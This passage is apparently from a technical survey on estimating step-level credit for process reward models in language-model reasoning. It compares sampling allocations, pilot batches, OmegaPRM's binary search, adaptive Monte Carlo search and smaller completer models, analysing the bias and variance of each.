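Combining several steps into one also smooths the credits. The combined credit of m neighbouring steps, V̂_(t+m) − V̂_t, has no more noise than one step's credit if the success rates are similar. The signal is m times as large if every step adds the same amount, and typically √m times as large if the steps' true credits vary independently around zero. If only one of the m steps has an effect, the signal doesn't grow, and the combined credit no longer identifies that step.

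Longer steps also save compute. By the earlier formula, labelling fifty steps with K = 8 requires generating as much text as 204 full solutions. If we combine the steps into ten groups of five, the same amount of text allows 37 completions at each prefix. Under the same assumptions as before, K/n, the ratio of average squared credit to average noise variance, rises from 0.16 to 3.7. A credit of typical size rises from 0.4 standard errors to 1.9.

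Grouping steps gives a much larger improvement than the blending methods, and it introduces no bias if we read each credit as belonging to the whole group. Dividing a group's credit equally among its five steps would bring back the blurring. Grouping can also hide opposite effects. If one step lowers the success rate by 0.30 and another in the same group restores it, their credits add up to zero.

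In *ReST-RL*, Zhoubian, Zhang and Tang (2025) define a step as one line of text. They argue that success rates are easier to estimate for lines than for single tokens, because each line changes the meaning more, and that larger units, such as blocks of code, would need rules specific to each subject. They did not compare different step lengths, and they say one line may not be the best choice everywhere.

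### Learned models that pool many problems

A model trained to predict success rates can use completions from thousands of other problems when it scores a new prefix. Each training label is noisy, but the noise averages out over prefixes that the model treats as similar. The usual cross-entropy loss allows this averaging because, with a fixed K, minimising the loss on the fraction of successes is the same as maximising the binomial probability of the counts. With enough data, the model therefore approaches the average success rate of similar prefixes.

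The quality of the credits then depends on which prefixes the model treats as similar. The prefixes before and after a step share nearly all their text, so the model's errors on them can be correlated. If the errors have a standard deviation of e at both prefixes and a correlation of ρ, the error in the difference has a variance of 2e²(1 − ρ). With e = 0.1 and ρ = 0.8, its standard error is 0.06, far below the 0.25 from eight completions per prefix at V = 0.5. But if the model misses a decisive change in the text, it will also predict nearly the same rate before and after that change. The critic in the VinePPO experiments ranked next steps little better than chance, which suggests that this can happen.

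Zhoubian and colleagues give a variance argument for learned success rates, which they use to guide a search for correct programs. They compare two ways of scoring a prefix from n samples. One writes n complete solutions and scores each with a reward model. The other writes only the next line n times and averages a value model's predictions. The argument depends on the identity

V_t(1 − V_t) = τ² + average of V_(t+1)(1 − V_(t+1))

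where τ² is again the variance of the success rates after the next step. Complete solutions vary because of everything still to come, while predictions after one line vary only by τ². With V_t = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, the variance per sample falls from 0.25 to 0.01.

The proof assumes that both models are right on average and that their errors have equal variance and do not depend on the text. It also assumes that each model makes the same error on all n samples, so taking more samples does not reduce it. Equal errors are plausible during a search with no known answer. When a program can check the answers, completions have no reward-model error, and the comparison is between e² + τ²/n for the value model and V_t(1 − V_t)/n for completions. With V_t = 0.5, τ = 0.1 and n = 8, the value model is more accurate if e is below 0.17. With n = 32, e must be below 0.09.

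Zhoubian and colleagues did not measure either variance. Their search with the value model averaged 61.5 per cent on six coding benchmarks. A similar search with a model trained on the same problems to score finished programs averaged 55.0 per cent. The value model clearly helped, but lower variance is only one possible reason.

The assumption of zero average error held only partly in tests by Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, 2026). They trained a process reward model on problems with images and compared its predictions with observed success rates. The errors centred on zero for the kinds of problem it had trained on, but were much larger for geometry problems withheld from training. When a weaker model wrote the completions, the predictions were too high on average, especially for unfamiliar problems. Some of the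 spread must be sampling noise in the observed rates, but it would not make the predictions too high on average.

Their explanation for the high predictions also applies to reinforcement learning, where a value model's predictions become outdated as the policy changes, much as stored completions do. Subtracting the predictions for two prefixes again cancels any error they share, but not an error that varies along the solution. Qiao and colleagues correct the predictions by combining several models and giving more weight to those that predict lower rates. This correction addresses the level of the success rate, but they don't test whether it improves estimates of how the rate changes between steps.

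The model in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* predicts a Beta distribution for each prefix instead of a single rate, so it also estimates its own uncertainty. When it chose among 16 candidate solutions, average accuracy was 1.3 to 3.4 points higher than with a standard process reward model, depending on the base model. The selection rule penalised solutions with many uncertain steps, so the gain does not show that the predicted rates were more accurate. Detection of wrong steps changed by only −0.6 to +1.2 points. The uncertainty of a credit also depends on the correlation between errors at neighbouring prefixes, which separate distributions for each prefix do not capture.

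A learned prediction can also serve as the prior for a few fresh completions. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *V0.5*, do this for the baseline of a whole problem. If the prediction is off by Δ and the average of the completions has a variance of σ², the best weight for the completions is

Δ²/(Δ² + σ²)

Δ is unknown, so the method estimates it from the disagreement between the prediction and the completions, after subtracting the largest variance that sampling alone could produce. If sampling noise alone could explain the disagreement, the completions get no weight. Zhang and colleagues report faster training and higher accuracy than GRPO on six mathematics benchmarks.

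The same rule would often erase a step's credit. It ignores the average of eight completions unless that average differs from the predicted success rate by more than 0.18. Suppose the model predicts 0.50 both before and after a step, and three of eight completions succeed before it and five of eight after it. The raw credit is +0.25. Both averages are within 0.18 of the prediction, so the method would replace each with 0.50, and the credit would be zero even if the step had helped.

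## Where should a limited number of completions be spent?

Smoothing changes the estimates after sampling. Another option is to change the sampling plan by moving completions from prefixes where they add little information to prefixes where they add more. The gain is small when the success rates along a solution are similar and large when most of them are close to 0 or 1. However, we can only find out which case applies by sampling.

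### Splitting completions between two prefixes

Let K₁ be the number of completions before a step and K₂ the number after it. If all completions cost the same and the total N is fixed, the task is to minimise

V₁(1 − V₁)/K₁ + V₂(1 − V₂)/K₂, with K₁ + K₂ = N

At the minimum, moving one completion from either prefix to the other no longer reduces the variance, so V(1 − V)/K² must be equal at both. Each K is therefore proportional to √(V(1 − V)), the standard deviation of a single score.

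At step 4 of the five-step example, the success rate rises from 0.60 to 0.90, so the standard deviation of a single completion's outcome is 0.49 before the step and 0.30 after it. The best split of 16 completions is ten before the step and six after it, but this lowers the standard error of the credit only from 0.203, with an equal split, to 0.197. An equal split never has more than twice the minimum variance, and it approaches that limit only when one success rate is very close to 0 or 1. The final score is already known after step 5, so all the completions used to credit that step should start before it.

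Completions from earlier prefixes are longer, so they take more compute. If a completion takes compute c, the same argument makes the best K proportional to √(V(1 − V)/c). A completion from before step 4 is twice as long as one from after it, which removes most of the reason for an uneven split. With enough compute for eight completions at each prefix, the best numbers are about 8.4 before the step and 7.2 after it, which reduces the variance by less than 1 per cent compared with an even split.

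When every step needs a credit, each intermediate estimate enters two credits, which multiplies its best K by √2 relative to the estimate for the bare problem. The table shows the allocation that minimises the sum of the five variances using the same compute as K = 8, equivalent to 24 full solutions.

| Where completions start | Success rate | Cost of one, in full solutions | Best number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
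| Before step 1 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 5.2 |
| After step 1 | 0.50 | 0.8 | 8.3 |
| After step 2 | 0.60 | 0.6 | 9.3 |
| After step 3 | 0.60 | 0.4 | 11.4 |
| After step 4 | 0.90 | 0.2 | 9.9 |

The total variance is only 7 per cent lower than with eight completions everywhere, even though this allocation uses the true success rates, which nobody would know in advance.

### Pilot batches

The possible gain is much larger when most prefixes are settled, meaning that their success rate is 0 or 1. One mixture that would explain the small average error in the VinePPO experiments has 78 per cent of prefixes settled and 22 per cent at a success rate of 0.5. With an average of nine completions per prefix, someone who knew which prefixes were settled could spend none on those and 41 on each of the others, which would cut the mean squared error by 78 per cent.

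A two-stage procedure is meant to obtain some of this gain without that knowledge. It samples a small pilot batch from every prefix, then samples the remaining completions from prefixes with mixed pilot results. It can miss an undecided prefix if all of that prefix's pilot completions happen to agree. The next table shows results for this procedure on the same mixture, again with an average of nine completions per prefix.

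| Pilot size | Undecided prefixes missed | Total completions where the pilot was mixed | Mean squared error compared with nine everywhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 12.5% | 30 | 37% higher |
| 6 | 3.1% | 20 | 30% lower |
| 8 | 0.8% | 13 | 25% lower |

A pilot of four completions makes the estimates worse overall, even though most of the undecided prefixes get 30 completions. Each undecided prefix that the pilot misses gets an estimate of 0 or 1 when its true rate is 0.5, and these large errors outweigh the improvement elsewhere.

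This failure occurs because the plug-in standard error is zero whenever the pilot scores all agree. A safer rule adds one success and one failure to the pilot counts before applying the square-root formula. Four successes out of four then give an estimated success rate of 5/6, and that prefix receives about three quarters as many completions as one with two successes out of four. The rule loses some of the saving because settled prefixes also receive more completions.

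### Stopping when a credit looks large

Using the pilot to stop sampling as soon as a credit looks large biases the estimate upward. Suppose we sample eight completions on each side of an idle step at V = 0.5. If the estimated credit is at least +0.25, we stop and report it. Otherwise we sample eight more on each side and report the result from all 16 per side.

The procedure stops after the first batch 23 per cent of the time, and the credit it reports in those cases averages +0.34. A first estimate that is high by chance is thus reported unchanged, while one that is low by chance is averaged with further samples. Over all cases the idle step receives an average credit of +0.038 instead of zero, and repeating the procedure on more solutions would not remove this error.

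Stopping at a large credit of either sign brings the idle step's average credit back to zero, by symmetry, but it still exaggerates real effects. A step that raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.6 would receive an average credit of +0.12 rather than the true +0.10. Repeated checking also produces more false detections. In the normal approximation, testing an idle step at the 5 per cent level after each of five equal batches gives at least one false detection about 14 per cent of the time.

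Stopping when the pilot scores agree biases the estimated success rate. With a pilot of four completions, and 12 more only if the results are mixed, the estimate averages 0.95 when the true rate is 0.9.

One remedy is to use the pilot only to decide how many fresh completions to sample, and to calculate the credit from the fresh ones, but this discards the pilot scores. We can keep them without bias if every prefix gets some fresh completions and the pilot's average has a fixed weight, such as one quarter. The usual pooled fraction doesn't keep the weight fixed, because the number of fresh completions depends on the pilot's result.

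### Binary search for the first error

Luo and colleagues' OmegaPRM saves completions by looking only for the first error in a solution with a wrong final answer. It stops there because earlier work had suggested that a process reward model needs labels only up to the first error. The method samples eight completions from the middle of the solution. If any of them is correct, it treats the first half as sound and searches the second half. If all eight fail, it searches the first half. It repeats this on the remaining part until that part is short enough to count as one step.

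In an example from the paper, tests after steps 4, 6 and 7 find that the fractions of correct completions are 0.25, 0.50 and 0, so the first error is at step 7.

Luo and colleagues aim to divide a solution into 16 pieces. Testing all 15 intermediate prefixes with eight completions each would take 120 completions, while binary search needs four tests, or 32 completions. If the error is equally likely to be in any piece, binary search also reduces the average amount of sampled text from the equivalent of 60 full solutions to 16. The number of tests it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so it saves more on longer solutions.

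OmegaPRM also stores its completions and searches those with wrong answers, so it does not need a new solution for each search. It favours wrong completions from prefixes with a high estimated success rate, where the model made an avoidable mistake, and gives lower priority to long completions and frequently visited prefixes. Luo and colleagues allowed up to 100 searches per question and trained on a random tenth of the 15 million labels. Binary search over 16 pieces reduces the number of tests per solution by a factor of only about four, so the rest of the 75-fold gain over exhaustive labelling comes from other parts of the system.

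A scorer trained on OmegaPRM's data reached 69.4 per cent accuracy when it weighted the votes of 64 Gemini Pro solutions to each of 500 competition problems. A scorer trained on exhaustive labels from the same Gemini model reached 67.2 per cent, the same as an unweighted vote. The difference is 11 problems, and the two datasets also contain different solutions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of binary search.

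### How one wrong test misleads the search

All K completions from a correct prefix with success rate V fail with probability (1 − V)^K. If this happens at the midpoint, the search moves to the first half, which contains no error. If the remaining tests all succeed, the search wrongly identifies the step just before the midpoint as the error.

Exhaustive labelling can expose this mistake. If no completion succeeds after piece 8 but one succeeds after piece 12, the earlier prefix must have had some chance of success, because the later prefix extends it. Binary search never samples the half it has discarded, so it has no such check.

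The table assumes that the error is in piece 15 of 16, so the search must correctly pass three sound prefixes, ending at pieces 8, 12 and 14, which all have the same success rate.

| Success rate of sound prefixes | One test fails, K = 8 | At least one of three fails, K = 8 | At least one of three fails, K = 32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 66% | 96% | 48% |
| 0.10 | 43% | 82% | 10% |
| 0.20 | 17% | 42% | 0.2% |
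| 0.30 | 6% | 16% | less than 0.1% |

Luo and colleagues reduce the risk by sampling 32 completions for each question and dropping questions whose completions all succeed or all fail. This removes the most extreme cases, but a question with a success rate of 0.05 still passes the filter 81 per cent of the time.

The opposite error occurs when a completion repairs the mistake and the search moves past it. Extra completions make this more likely, as with any label that requires only one success. They therefore cannot make the search reliable by themselves.

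If we only need to know whether any completion succeeds, we can stop sampling at the first correct one. With a limit of 32 completions, a prefix with V = 0.5 would need only two on average, while a prefix with V = 0 would use all 32. But stopping early would badly bias the fraction of successes. At V = 0.5, one success divided by the number of attempts would average 0.69. Luo and colleagues train on the fraction of successes, which in their test gave more accurate judgements of individual steps than the one-success label, 70.1 per cent compared with 63.3.

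Even a search that always finds the error doesn't measure every step's credit. In the example with tests after steps 4, 6 and 7, the rise from 0.25 to 0.50 can only be credited to steps 5 and 6 together. With eight completions per test, the rise has a standard error of 0.23, so it may be noise. The search also has no error to find in a correct solution, whose steps can still differ greatly in credit.

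### More solutions or more completions per prefix

Someone building a training set must also decide whether to write new solutions or sample more completions from the prefixes of existing ones. Setlur and colleagues varied this balance while increasing the size of the dataset. They trained a scorer on each dataset and used it to guide a search with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. Favouring new solutions made the search more accurate when the dataset was small, but favouring more completions per prefix worked better when it was larger, which they attribute to lower label noise.

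The result for small budgets makes sense if the scorer averages the labels of similar prefixes, because noise in each label then matters less. New solutions also add new kinds of step to the training data. But these reasons would favour new solutions at any budget, so something else must change as the dataset grows. New solutions to the same problems may become repetitive, or the scorer may start to fit the noise in individual labels. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

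Setlur and colleagues sampled 20 completions per prefix for their final training data and collected more than 300,000 pairs of a prefix and its estimated success rate. At V = 0.5, a credit computed from two such estimates has a standard error of 0.16, so individual credits remain noisy.

They chose the prefixes with a "first pit" rule. They used part of the budget to find prefixes with a success rate above a threshold, then took wrong solutions that continue from those prefixes and looked for the first step after which the estimated success rate is zero. They added the prefixes up to that step to the training set and sampled many completions from each to make the estimate more accurate. In their comparison, this rule gave better search results than randomly sampled solutions, especially when there were few solutions to start from.

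The rule ensures that the data include large drops in success rate, which random sampling might rarely find. But it uses noisy estimates to select both the promising prefix and the pit, so calculating the training label from only the later completions would avoid a selection error.

### Adaptive Monte Carlo Search

*From Static to Dynamic* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes Adaptive Monte Carlo Search (AMCS), which adjusts the number of completions for each prefix during labeling. AMCS starts with six completions and divides them into three groups by length and by the probability the model assigned to the text. It measures each group's uncertainty as half the width of a Wilson interval. It keeps sampling until every group's uncertainty is below 0.1, the groups' combined uncertainty is at most 0.1, or the total reaches 32 completions.

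AMCS spent an average of 20.0 completions on prefixes with an estimated success rate between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 6.9 on those below 0.2 and 7.1 on those above 0.8. This ratio of nearly three is larger than the square-root rule would produce, because AMCS is designed to give every prefix the same margin of error, which requires K to be proportional to V(1 − V). The square-root rule minimises the total variance instead, by making K proportional to the square root of V(1 − V).

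The reported averages also imply a low confidence level. Ma and colleagues give 1.96 standard errors as an example, but a prefix whose completions all agree would then need about 16 completions to reach a margin of 0.1, and a prefix near V = 0.5 would reach the limit of 32. One standard error, or about 68 per cent confidence, fits the averages much better. With three equal groups, a prefix whose completions all agree could then stop at six, and one near V = 0.5 would need about 22.

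The credit for an idle step would then have a standard error of about 0.16 with 20 completions per prefix at V = 0.5, and about the same with seven at V = 0.9. With a fixed 16 completions per prefix, the standard errors would be 0.18 and 0.11. AMCS therefore makes the noise more even, mostly by allowing more noise where the success rate is high. Stopping early on unanimous results also biases estimates of high success rates upwards and estimates of low ones downwards.

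The grouping does not improve the estimate, because AMCS weights each group's success rate by that group's share of the completions, and the sum is just the overall fraction of successes. AMCS also generates each new completion from the prefix before assigning it to a group, so it cannot control which group the completion will join.

Ma and colleagues labelled about 200,000 solutions in roughly a week on four processors and trained a scorer with 7 billion parameters. They compared it with four other scorers, including one trained on Math-Shepherd's data and one trained on human labels. When the scorers guided a step-by-step search (beam search) by four models, the AMCS scorer's average over four benchmarks was 1.5 to 3.1 percentage points above that of the best alternative.

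These gains are weak evidence for adaptive sampling because none of the four alternatives was the same system with a fixed number of completions, and their training data differed in other ways. Ma and colleagues describe a fixed number of 16 completions as the usual practice and cite OmegaPRM, which used eight. Their description of the training data also names MATH500, one of the four test benchmarks. On AIME, another of those benchmarks, the best alternative matched AMCS's score for one of the four models.

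In reinforcement learning with PPO, a Qwen mathematics model reached 61.6 per cent on MATH500 with the AMCS scorer, compared with 55.6 for the best of three other scorers. Both results are well below the 82.1 per cent that *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (Xiong, Payani and Fekri, 2026) reports for the same model without this training. The test settings may differ, but the gap makes it hard to tell whether the training helped.

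### Completions from a smaller model

A smaller model can supply more completions for the same compute. Xiong and colleagues use one for some tasks in a method that trains a model to alternate between planning a step and writing it out. For each training problem, they choose four steps at random and compare alternative versions of each, using eight completions per version. A fine-tuned model with 1.5 billion parameters writes the completions for one set of competition problems and for logic puzzles. On harder mathematics and science questions, it is too weak compared with the model being trained, so that model writes its own completions.

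As with any substitute completer, sampling more completions from the small model gives a better estimate of the small model's step credits rather than those of the model it replaces. A constant gap between the two models' success rates does not bias the credits. If the small model's success rate is 0.15 lower both before and after a step, the gap cancels in the difference.

Credit estimated with the small model is biased when the gap between its success rate and the original model's changes at the step. For example, a step might introduce an advanced identity that the original model can use but the small model cannot. The original model's success rate rises from 0.50 to 0.70. The small model's rate falls from 0.40 to 0.20, because it could have finished by trial and error without the identity. The step's estimated credit is then −0.20 instead of +0.20, and more completions reduce the noise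 in this estimate but not the bias.

Some bias is worth accepting if the original completions are few. If the small model costs 1/r as much per completion and both models have success rates near V, it gives a lower mean squared error when

squared bias < [2V(1 − V)/K] · (1 − 1/r)

With r = 5 and V = 0.5, the small model gives a more accurate estimate than eight completions per prefix from the original model if its bias is below 0.22, but the bias must be below 0.045 to improve on 200. Small models are therefore better suited to low budgets, where sampling noise causes more error than bias.

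Xiong and colleagues tested whether completers with 1.5 billion and 8 billion parameters could predict if a prefix was still solvable. They counted a prefix as solvable if at least one of many completions by the base model succeeded, and counted a completer's prediction as positive if any of its own completions did. The two completers had similar accuracy, and the smaller one was much faster. But even when two completers' predictions match on whether success is possible, their estimates of which steps make it more likely can differ.

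Training on pairs requires knowing only which of two versions of a step is better. This is easier than measuring a step's credit, because both versions follow the same prefix, so the success rate before the step cancels out when the two are compared. One method keeps a pair if the logarithms of the two estimated success rates differ by more than 0.4, which means that one rate must be more than about 1.5 times the other.

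That margin filters out less noise than it appears to. Their method weights each completion to correct for differences between the models, but they expect the weights to be mild when the models are similar, so the estimate should be close to an ordinary fraction of successes. With ordinary fractions from eight completions, four successes against six would be enough to pass the margin, and two equally good versions at V = 0.5 would pass it 49 per cent of the time.

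Using the logarithm also changes where completions are most useful. The standard error of a log success rate is roughly √((1 − V)/(KV)), so the best K is proportional to √((1 − V)/V). A prefix with a success rate of 0.1 should receive nine times as many completions as one at 0.9. With an ordinary difference, the two should receive the same number.
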